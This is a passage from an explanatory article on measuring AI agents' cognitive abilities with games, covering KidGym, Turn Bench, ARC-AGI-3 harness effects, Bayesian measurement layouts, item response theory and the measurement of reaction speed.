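| Memory Decode | Recall which items were paired | Memory, learning |

Ye and colleagues kept several other demands low. Models choose from a list of actions such as picking up a key, so they don't have to steer. Labels identify the objects, and an on-screen "backpack" shows what the player is carrying. Layouts are random, and each model played 100 episodes of every task at each of three levels.

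A model's score for an ability is

100 × average over tasks of (0.2p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.5p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its success rates at the three levels. The average includes every task that targets the ability, even if the task also targets another one.

| | Execution | Memory | Learning | Planning | Perception reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 67 | 84 | 30 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 70 | 79 | 31 | 48 |
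| o3 | 95 | 67 | 80 | 30 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88 | 46 | 57 | 17 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 49 | 43 | 7 | 21 |
| University students | 96 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

(The published learning score for GPT-5 is 98, but its results on the four learning tasks work out at 84.)

GPT-5's results on the separate tasks don't suggest a mediocre memory, although its overall memory score does. It scored almost 100 on Selection and 100 on Memory Decode. Nearly all the points it lost were on Memory Filling (54) and Memory Maze (16). On the ordinary Filling task, with the target picture in view, it scored 53. Hiding the picture therefore didn't hurt its performance, but its trouble with completing pictures still lowered its memory score.

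The memory tasks also require less remembering than they seem to, because the harness gives the model all the earlier pictures again at every step. The model only has to find and use the right one. Ye and colleagues account for this by defining memory for language models as keeping track of earlier information and using it. That ability is useful, but a high score doesn't show that a model could do the tasks without being given the earlier pictures again.

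Counting affects the planning score in a similar way. In most failures, the model mistook a small cluster of items for a single item, which is a problem with vision. When the researchers enlarged each grid square from 64 to 96 pixels across, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate at the easiest level rose from 0.54 to 0.79, and o3's rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Puzzle has a different problem. Even at its easiest level, the best success rate was 0.30, close to the 0.25 that guessing would give.

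Scores also depended on the instructions. In the main experiment, models had to answer with a single letter. When Ye and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4o's execution score rose from 23 to about 60. Although o3 reasons before answering anyway, its success on the hardest mazes rose from 0.27 to 0.73, and its overall planning score would rise from 30 to about 50. A low planning score in the table may therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked for the answer, although they write that the change made no substantial difference to o3.

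### Turn Bench

Turn Bench won the prize for tests of executive functions in the Google DeepMind hackathon. One of its two creators, zxsimon, explains the principles behind it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. A game should be simple to play and have a clear winning strategy that corresponds to the ability being tested. Ideally, each wrong strategy should also indicate that a particular ability is missing.

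In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon its plan. In one episode, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

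The Battle Games are a simplified version of Pokémon, with three creatures on each side. The player has to discover which creatures do well against which, and the matchups or the opponent's behaviour may then change. In one game, Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn but spent the next ten turns testing the others again. When it settled on a plan, the matchups reversed, and it didn't look for a new one. zxsimon attributes this to weak working memory and a lack of flexibility.

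The Claude example is more convincing evidence of inflexibility, because the model had noticed the problem and still didn't change course. Qwen's behaviour could also come from poor judgement about how much evidence it needed. Overall scores are harder to interpret than either example, because some models made basic reasoning errors at the start of the Farm Games and had no chance of winning by the time the goal changed. All four variants change the goal, so a control version with a constant goal would help to separate these early errors from inflexibility.

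The software also ends a game early if the player can no longer win or, in the Farm Games, awards a win as soon as the player switches to the right strategy. This saves money and focuses the Farm Games result on the decision to switch. The early win assumes that the player would have carried out the new plan, which zxsimon says models almost always did.

Five people tried the games and found them easy, so the rules were probably not too confusing. However, five people are too few for a useful human baseline.

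### ARC-AGI-3

Turn Bench gives its players a goal and later changes it, whereas players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, have to work out the goal for themselves. At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but no instructions or list of objects (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

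According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four components of "agentic intelligence":

- exploration, or getting information by acting;
- modelling, or working out rules that predict what will happen;
- goal-setting, or identifying what to aim for;
- planning and execution.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 rely only on "core knowledge", meaning basic notions, such as objects, that people don't need to learn from a particular culture. They don't require language or quick reactions, and their rules don't involve chance. This design is good at excluding specialised knowledge, but an agent needs all four components to finish a game, so a low score doesn't show which one failed.

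The score depends on how many actions the agent takes to complete each level, compared with the median for people who completed it. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median. Scores rose quickly. The best model scored 0.51% at launch. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, called the benchmark the only one for general agentic intelligence that AI systems had not yet mastered. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

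Those figures depend heavily on the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the difference for two of the models below in an article on the competition's December results:

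| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

This comparison works as a support test. GPT-6 Astra could clearly explore, find the rules and plan well enough to finish almost every level. Most of what it lost under the Standard harness came from having to rely on its own notes. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose harness discarded all its private reasoning after each action. ARC Prize did not include memory in the four components it listed for GPT-6 Astra, but the organisers' description of the December results, as Faisal reports it, does.

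A harness can also give a model a method for working through a game. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in ARC Prize's tests and 95.35% with Schema. Schema also gave Sol a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game where it had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Even so, the increase is large enough to show that the July score greatly understated what Sol could do with help organising its work.

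With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The median leaves out people who didn't complete the level, so Astra did better than a typical successful player. But scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the best models. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are tightly bounded and have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world problems.

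### How far results from small games carry over

Simplifying a game removes other explanations for a failure, but it also removes much of what makes complex games difficult. In KidGym, for example, a model can plan a route without having to steer along it. zxsimon compares small games to chess puzzles, which can show whether someone has mastered a particular tactic but not whether they will win a whole game.

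Some KidGym tasks combine two simpler ones, so they can be used to check how far the results carry over. If remembering and planning are separate steps, a model's success rate in Memory Maze should be roughly its rate in Selection multiplied by its rate in Maze. Similarly, its rate in Memory Filling should be roughly the product of its rates in Selection and Filling. The table compares these predictions with the actual results at the easiest level.

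| Model | Memory Filling, predicted | Memory Filling, actual | Memory Maze, predicted | Memory Maze, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Adding a memory requirement significantly lowered every model's success in Memory Maze. Ye and colleagues conclude that it did so in Memory Filling too, but there the first four models did about as well as they had with the picture in view. With 100 episodes per task, differences of a few points can't be distinguished from chance.

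The predictions may fail for Memory Maze because it requires a different kind of memory. Selection and Memory Filling both require the model to remember what something looked like. In Memory Maze, it has to remember where the diamond was and match that place to one of the chests. None of the six single-ability tasks tests this. Or the models may have trouble planning a route while keeping track of a location. A control task with the same chests but no doors or keys would help decide between these explanations. If GPT-5 found the diamond only 62% of the time in this task too, memory for places would account for the shortfall.

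Predictions for larger games are even riskier, because a strategy game may involve dozens of demands that no small task has measured. zxsimon argues that a good test should either closely match how people will use the model or give stable results across a range of prompts and settings, and admits that Turn Bench does neither. Small games are most useful for suggesting why an agent fails at a complex one. A tester can then check that explanation in the complex game, for example by adding a display of past locations and seeing whether the agent plays better.

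## Inferring one agent's abilities from tasks with mixed demands

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) describes an Animal-AI task in which a reward disappears behind one of three walls. To reach it, the agent has to go over a ramp and around the correct wall. The agent needs object permanence to know that the reward still exists, memory to keep track of which wall hides it, and navigation to get there. If the agent fails, the result doesn't show which of these abilities it lacked.

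The agent's results on other tasks can narrow down the cause of a failure. If it gets over ramps and round walls when the reward is in view, and does well at tasks that mainly require memory, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation. Burden and colleagues call this *triangulation*. Control tasks and factorial designs support the same kind of inference, but someone has to build matched versions of the task. Triangulation can use any tasks the agent has already done, as long as they are varied enough and the tester knows what each one demands.

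### How a measurement layout works

Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a calculation with a *measurement layout*, a Bayesian model that links a task's demands and an agent's abilities to the agent's results. The model starts with a range of possible values for each ability, and the results make some of those values more likely than others.

The tester first records the demands of every task instance. For the simplest Animal-AI tasks, these were the distance to the reward, how small it was, and whether it started behind the agent. The tester then lists the unknown properties of the agent, which are of three kinds:

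- abilities, such as navigation and vision;
- biases, such as a tendency to turn right, which affect the results although the task doesn't require them;
- noise, which covers successes and failures that nothing else in the model explains.

Formulas connect the two lists. For a single ability, the usual choice is

P(step succeeds) = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the ability equals the demand, the step succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time if the ability is two units higher than the demand, and 12% if it is two units lower. An ability therefore has the same units as its demand. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres steers to a reward 20 metres away on about half its attempts.

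The published formulas for the simple tasks are

navigation step = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

vision step = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

Here "behind" is 1 for a reward behind the agent, 0.5 for one beside it and 0 for one in front, so a reward behind the agent is treated as 1.5 times as far away as it is. "Side" is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for the middle. In the competition data, more distant rewards also tend to be behind the agent, and this formula fixes the relative importance of distance and position in advance instead of estimating it.

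Navigation and vision are non-compensatory, so the layout multiplies the two steps and then allows for noise:

P(success) = (1 − noise) × navigation step × vision step + noise × ν

The constant ν is 1 minus the agent's average success rate.

These formulas run forwards, from a profile to predicted results. To find the profile, the tester runs them backwards using Bayes' rule:

P(profile | results) ∝ P(profile) × P(results | profile)

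A profile becomes more probable if it would have made the observed results likely. There are too many possible profiles to check one by one, so a program draws a large sample in which more probable profiles appear more often. The sample's average is the estimate, and the sample's spread shows the uncertainty. To predict the result of a new task, the tester puts the task's demands into the formulas for each sampled profile and averages the predictions.

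### A worked example with two abilities

Suppose an agent's memory is either weak (1 second) or strong (5 seconds), and its navigation is either weak (1 metre) or strong (5 metres). All four combinations are equally likely at first. In one task, the reward is hidden for 3 seconds and lies 3 metres away. In another, it is also 3 metres away but stays in view, so the memory step always succeeds. There is no noise in either task.

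An agent with strong memory and strong navigation fails the hidden-reward task 22% of the time (1 − 0.88 × 0.88). An agent with one strong and one weak ability fails 90% of the time, and an agent with two weak abilities fails 99% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule to these failure rates gives the probabilities in the table.

| Memory, navigation | At first | After failing once with a hidden reward | After also succeeding once with a visible reward | After two failures and two successes |
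|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, strong | 25% | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Strong, weak | 25% | 30% | 9% | 2% |
| Weak, strong | 25% | 30% | 65% | 91% |
| Weak, weak | 25% | 33% | 10% | 2% |

The first failure makes it unlikely that the agent is strong in both memory and navigation, but it hardly distinguishes the other three profiles. The success with the visible reward is evidence of strong navigation, which leaves weak memory as the best explanation for the failure. After two results of each kind, the tester can be fairly confident that the agent has strong navigation and weak memory.

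The tester can now predict how well the agent will do on a task it has never tried. If the reward is right beside the agent and hidden for only 1 second, an agent with weak memory should succeed 50% of the time and one with strong memory 98%. Weighting these two rates by the probabilities in the last column gives a predicted success rate of 54%.

### Demands that always rise together

Now suppose that no task has a visible reward, and that the wait in seconds always equals the distance in metres. If both demands are d, an agent with strong memory and weak navigation succeeds with probability

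σ(5 − d) × σ(1 − d)

An agent with weak memory and strong navigation succeeds with probability σ(1 − d) × σ(5 − d), the same as an agent with strong memory and weak navigation. The two profiles predict identical results in every task, so they stay equally probable however many episodes the agent plays. The tester would eventually learn that one ability is strong and the other weak, but would never learn which one is strong.

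The averages would also be misleading. With half the probability on each profile, the estimates average 3 for both memory and navigation. An agent with those two medium abilities would succeed 25% of the time when d is 3, compared with about 10% for the real agent. The tester should therefore check how the estimates vary together across the sampled profiles.

If the two demands rose together at different rates, an evaluator could in principle tell them apart from the exact shape of the agent's success curve, but only if the formulas were exactly right. Adding some tasks with a visible reward is much safer.

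In real test sets, questions that demand one ability often demand others too. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used measurement layouts to profile six language models from their answers to about 19,500 benchmark questions. Language models rated each question's demands on 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tended to demand many abilities at once. Working memory ended up in a group with cognitive flexibility, metacognition and pattern recognition, so a low estimate for that group can't show whether working memory is the weak part.

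### Products, averages and weakest links

The inferred profile also depends on how the tester assumes abilities combine. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) compares two rules that psychometricians have used for decades. The compensatory rule adds the abilities before applying the logistic function. The non-compensatory rule applies the function to each ability and multiplies the results.

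Tamano and colleagues worked out the errors that result when a tester applies the additive rule to results that follow the product rule. For people who are strong in one ability and weak in the other, the additive rule mainly underestimates the stronger one. Under that rule, the strong ability should have made up for the weak one, so each failure lowers the estimate of the strong ability. For people near the average on both abilities, the rule slightly overestimates both.

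Earlier studies found that the two rules gave similar errors on average, especially when people who were good at one ability were usually good at the other. A tester could therefore choose the wrong rule without noticing. The resulting errors are worst for uneven profiles, which testers most want to find.

Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers a range of rules. For each ability a task demands, they calculate a margin m, the ability minus the demand. They then combine the margins into one number:

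z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τm))

The probability of success is σ(z). The constant α makes all tasks easier or harder. When τ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins, so abilities compensate for each other. As τ grows, the result approaches the lowest margin, and the weakest ability decides. For example, suppose an agent exceeds one demand by 3, falls short of another by 1, and α is 0:

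| Rule | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Average of the margins | 73% |
| τ = 1 | 42% |
| τ = 2 | 34% |
| Lowest margin only | 27% |
| Product of the two steps | 26% |

The weakest-link and product rules nearly agree here, but they differ when an agent handles every demand equally well, because only the product rule makes a task harder simply for requiring more abilities. With a margin of 1 on each of two demands, the weakest-link rule gives 73% for any value of τ, and the product rule gives 53%.

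To choose τ, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known ability profiles and tried to recover those profiles from the simulated results. With plain averaging, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.61 for the worst-recovered ability. With τ = 1 it was 0.76, the best of the five settings they tried. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that real models combine abilities this way, because the same rule generated the simulated results. A tester could compare the rules on real data by checking which one best predicts results left out of the calculation.

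### Methods that need many agents

A measurement layout can profile a single agent because the tester specifies what each task demands. Standard psychometric methods instead use results from a group to estimate what tests have in common or how hard they are.

Factor analysis looks for hidden factors behind the correlations between tests, but a single agent's scores have no correlations to explain.

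Even testing a large group of agents may not help to separate abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general ability. But developers may have improved many separate abilities at the same time, in which case the scores can't separate them.

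Small samples also cause problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a three-factor model of 29 language models fitted worse than social scientists normally accept. The researchers who had built the three-factor model said they expected this with so few language models.

Item response theory estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each agent. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the same curve as a measurement layout:

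P(agent solves task) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted this model to 11 agents' attempts at 250 computer security tasks. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the strongest group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest. Sixty-six tasks had a difficulty above the best agent's ability. These difficulties show how rarely the 11 agents solved each task, but not whether a task was hard because of its memory demands or for some other reason.

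*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains the difference with two kinds of curve. An item curve shows how success at one task changes across agents of different ability. An agent curve shows how one agent's success changes across tasks of different difficulty. If the difficulty comes from the task itself, a tester can draw the second curve without any other agents. *Beyond the high score* (2025) applies measurement layouts to social games and notes that layouts treat demands as observed, while item response theory has to estimate them.

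Burden and colleagues object that estimates from item response theory can change when testers add new agents or tasks, which happens constantly in AI. If the Rasch model fits perfectly, the gaps between task difficulties should stay the same whoever takes the test, so this objection is strongest when the fit is poor or the group is small, both of which are common. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test takers and far more questions than human tests, and that the models' abilities may form clusters. Bulut (2026) reports in *Model or Scaffold?* that Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found 30 test takers were too few to estimate question properties well.

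Bulut's own study shows that models and harnesses can be as hard to separate as two demands. It covers 166 runs of coding agents, each combining a language model with a harness. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and the harness for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so it was very hard to tell a good model from a good harness. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to compare, the shares were 81% and 14%. These figures are also imprecise, because they come from only ten models and ten harnesses.

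Measurement layouts can still depend on comparing an agent with a group. In the formula that Prunty and colleagues use, raising every ability by one unit and lowering α by one leaves all the predictions unchanged. When they estimated α separately for each simulated agent, they recovered the shape of the profiles well (a correlation of 0.92) but not their overall level (0.12). Using the same α for all 20 agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98, but the levels then had meaning only relative to the other agents. Burden and colleagues avoid this by leaving out α and assuming that an agent whose ability equals a demand will succeed at that step half the time.

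### Profiles of the competition agents

In their first study, Burden and colleagues used results from the 2019 Animal-AI competition. They profiled 68 agents separately, each from its results on 69 instances of simple tasks with a reward in the open. The table shows four of these agents, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
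|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| Sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 |

The last two agents had similar success rates but opposite profiles. The results suggest that cocel sees small rewards fairly well but can't travel far, while ocorcoll-AI travels further but needs larger rewards.

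Burnell and colleagues had contrasted the patterns of failure of Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, and the two agents' profiles also differ, especially in navigation. But Juohmaru's profile is less informative than it looks, because its estimates are close to the model's starting averages and the 69 results narrowed the uncertainty only modestly. The model started with every navigation level from 0 to 5.3 equally likely, which gives an average of 2.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. For vision, the starting average was 0.95 and the standard deviation was 0.55.

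The layout also missed some of Sparklemotion's unusual behaviour. Its estimated noise was 0.31, only slightly higher than Juohmaru's 0.26, although its failures were much more scattered. Burnell and colleagues had found that Sparklemotion did much better when the reward was on its left, but the layout estimated its side bias at 0.01 ± 0.81. Their earlier analysis used 99 instances, which may explain part of the disagreement.

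To test the predictions, Burden and colleagues held out a random 20% of the instances, profiled each agent from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layouts predicted results more accurately than the agent's average success rate did.

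For agents that almost always succeed, the average is hard to beat, and the published formulas make it harder. They limit the vision step's probability of success to σ(1.9), or 87%, even with the highest visual ability and the largest reward, but the best agents succeeded 99% of the time. A curve with adjustable steepness would remove the 87% limit.

Other methods may also predict results better than measurement layouts do. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), layouts predicted results in social scenarios about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. A tester who only needs predictions might prefer XGBoost. A layout's numbers are also supposed to explain the results, which is the reason to use one, so it matters whether the explanations are right.

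### A blind test with simulated agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues ran a second study with agents whose abilities they had specified. They split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated a pass or fail for each agent on each of 2,188 instances from O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object-permanence tests. Team B saw only the results and had to work out what each agent could do.

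The layout was larger this time, with seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, travel on flat ground, and separate abilities for coping with ramps, platforms and lava. The object-permanence step always succeeded when nothing hid the reward. When something did, success depended on both object permanence and memory, and the step became harder as the number of hiding places grew.

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one weakness, such as difficulty with lava or small rewards. The teams also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the root-mean-square error for all 30 agents, and for the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in Team B's layout.

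| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents that fitted the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.5 if they were all 0 or 1. An error of 0.28 for object permanence is therefore large, while 0.13 is good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one. The improvement didn't extend to memory and vision, which had slightly larger errors among the 13 agents that fitted the layout.

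Team B made some mistakes because the layout tied different demands together. Agent 17 had object permanence but a poor memory. Team B found the memory problem but also gave the agent a reduced score for object permanence, because the layout made that step depend on memory. Other mistakes came from features missing from the layout. Agent 8 usually failed when the object hiding the reward was very green, but the layout didn't include colour, so Team B instead reported a slight weakness with lava.

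The noise estimates were also hard to interpret. Agent 2 passed a random half of the instances, and its estimated noise was 0.98. Agent 3 passed a random tenth, and its estimated noise was only 0.11, although its results were equally unrelated to the demands. The estimates differ because ν was set to 1 minus the average success rate. For Agent 3, ν was about 0.9, so a noise level of 0.11 was enough to produce a success rate of 10%.

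On held-out instances, the layout predicted better than the average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, tied for four and did worse for five. But accurate predictions didn't guarantee a correct explanation. Agent 23 could find hidden rewards in tasks modelled on an experiment with three cups, but not in the other object-permanence tasks. Only the cup tasks had no platforms, so Team B concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms as well as weak object permanence. The layout's Brier score for this agent was 0.012, the best of all 30, compared with 0.250 when using the average success rate. But "fails on platforms" and "fails outside the cup tasks" predicted nearly the same results in this battery, because it had no cup task with a platform to distinguish them.

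Team B also failed to catch Agents 15 and 16, which imitated object permanence by going to where they had last seen the reward. This rule worked in every task except some based on an experiment with chicks. In those tasks, the reward rolls away and the lights go out. While it is dark, the reward changes direction and rolls behind a screen. When the lights come back on, the agent has to infer that the reward is behind the screen, the only place it could be hidden. An agent that goes to where it last saw the reward ends up in lava.

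Only 36 of the 2,188 instances tested object permanence in this way. Agent 15 succeeded in 99% of all instances and Agent 16 in 94%, so their few revealing failures had little effect on the estimates. Team B concluded that both agents had object permanence.

Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tasks that would expose such a rule. A tester could also compare predicted and actual results separately for each type of task. Agent 15 failed every chick task in which its rule led it into lava, while a profile with near-perfect abilities would predict success in most of them.

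## Measuring reaction speed

The methods described so far would work for any ability. For reaction speed, a tester can also simply time the agent, but the measured time covers everything from an event in the game to the agent's action in response, and the agent's thinking is only one part of that.

### The parts of a response

Suppose a language model is steering a snake and an obstacle appears ahead. The model first needs a picture that shows the obstacle. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sent models one picture per second, so even a fast model could see an event up to a second late. The picture then travels over a network, the model computes an answer, and the answer travels back. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of real-time minigames, connects each agent directly to its game, because passing every picture and action through a central server added to the delay.

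A game may not accept an action immediately. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *response latency*, the time from the observation to the agent's answer, from *action age*, the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. In one of the paper's games, a snake moved every 667 ms and the model took 824 ms to answer "left". The turn was safe in the picture the model had seen, but the snake had moved on by the time the turn took effect, and it died. If the picture came from the start of a move, the response latency was 824 ms but the action age was two full moves, or 1,334 ms.

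The average person takes about 0.25 seconds to react to something they see, according to *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018). Testers often convert delays into frames. At 60 frames per second, a delay of 0.25 seconds means acting on a picture that is 0.25 × 60 = 15 frames old. In that time, an object that crosses a 600-pixel screen in one second moves 150 pixels.

The rate and precision of an agent's actions are separate from its reaction delay. Firoiu and colleagues note that top professionals at the strategy game StarCraft rarely exceed 400 actions per minute, while an agent that acts on every second frame takes 1,800. Even with a human delay of 15 frames, such an agent could control its units far more closely than any person. A program that sends exact coordinates also avoids the aiming errors people make with a mouse.

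Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind left speed out of their ten cognitive faculties because so many things affect it. They consider speed partly cognitive, since it depends on how a system approaches a problem and how well it finds relevant knowledge, but it also depends on hardware and network speed. They still want testers to measure it because a self-driving car, for example, has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly.

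### Changing the time available

A tester can change the timing of a game in several ways:

| Change | What the tester does | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the game until the agent answers | How well the agent plays when thinking costs no game time |
| Fixed delay | Holds every action back for a set number of frames | How much a given delay costs |
| Different speed | Slows the game down or speeds it up | Whether the agent can keep up with a given pace |
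| Action cap | Limits the number of actions in a period | How much the score depends on frequent actions |

Firoiu and colleagues added a fixed delay by putting the agent's actions in a queue. With a delay of five steps, the game carries out the action the agent chose five steps earlier. They trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 ms. Longer delays clearly lowered the scores in five games and had mixed effects in Ms. Pac-Man.

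Those agents trained separately for each delay, so they may also have learned to play differently. To isolate speed, the tester needs to keep the same way of deciding and change only when the actions take effect. Suppose a scripted player in a shooting game always decides in the same way, and the tester delays its actions by different amounts. These are invented figures for its hit accuracy, the share of its shots that hit:

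| Added delay | Hit accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 50 ms | 84% |
| 100 ms | 48% |
| 200 ms | 15% |
| 500 ms | 0% |

Accuracy falls to half its starting level at a delay of 100 ms. A curve of accuracy against delay measures how much the game depends on reaction speed, and it would be flat for chess without a clock. If the tester also knows an agent's usual delay, they can use the curve to estimate how many points the agent loses because of it.

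Few agents can play with no delay at all, so Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, devised a way to find out how much of an agent's loss comes from lateness. In a version of the shooter Doom that advances every 28.6 ms, they compared a small trained model with the scripted player it had learned to imitate. They ran the script once without any wait, and again with a wait for the model's server before every action:

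- cost of time = script's accuracy − waiting script's accuracy
- cost of worse decisions = waiting script's accuracy − model's accuracy

On a Windows computer, time accounted for a loss of 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions for a loss of 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer that almost never skipped a game step, the loss from time disappeared, but worse decisions still accounted for a loss of 5.6 points. So about half of the loss on the Windows computer came from the computer rather than the model's decisions, which supports DeepMind's reason for treating speed separately.

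Calculating the effect of a typical delay is no substitute for testing in live play. The model usually answered in about 2 ms, well within one step of the game, so a calculation based on its response times predicted almost no loss of accuracy. In live play, however, accuracy fell by 14.8 points.

### How timing changes other demands

Slowing a game down can make it harder for an agent to remember what has happened. Suppose an agent receives one picture per second and keeps the last 20. At normal speed, these cover 20 seconds of the game. At quarter speed they cover only 5, so an enemy that disappeared behind a wall ten seconds ago in game time is no longer in the agent's record.

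Slowing the game also makes prediction easier. An agent that takes two seconds to answer has to predict two seconds of play at normal speed, but only half a second at quarter speed. If its score rises, the tester can't tell how much of the improvement came from having time to respond and how much from having less to predict.

A fixed delay has the opposite effect, because the agent must work out what the game will look like when its action arrives. It must also track the actions already in the queue. With six possible actions and a delay of five steps, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible queues.

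Firoiu and colleagues gave some of their agents a neural network that predicted the state of the game after the delay. They tested the agents in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee against Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK. With a delay of six steps, or 200 ms, an agent without prediction lost all six games, while one with prediction won three of eight. The sample is small, but both agents had the same delay, so reaction speed can't explain the difference.

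Changing the delay can change which ability a game mainly tests. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) describes a simple fighting game in which a player with a short delay can see an attack coming and respond, while a player with a longer delay has to guess what the opponent intends. With no delay, play became purely reactive, and with a very long delay it became nearly random. A score-against-delay curve from this game would reflect opponent modelling as well as speed.

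### OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and fair contests with people

Lehman and Miikkulainen suggested in 2015 that game tests could limit an AI to human reaction times. This became more important as programs began to beat professionals at fast games. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) acknowledges that the main criticism of its agents was their reaction time of 33 ms, compared with over 200 ms for people. It partly defends them by noting that their character, Captain Falcon, has slow attacks and so gains less from quick reactions than most popular characters.

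OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 at the five-against-five game Dota 2 in April 2019, had a reaction time much closer to a person's. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second. It reacted to events in 217 ms on average, compared with the roughly 250 ms that the paper gives as typical for people.

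The contest can be unequal even when average reaction times are similar. OpenAI Five received all the information available to its team at every step, while a person has to click around the map to see it. Its reaction time also stayed the same whatever was happening, whereas a person watching one fight may notice another late. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the difference in access to information but don't believe it significantly biased the comparison.

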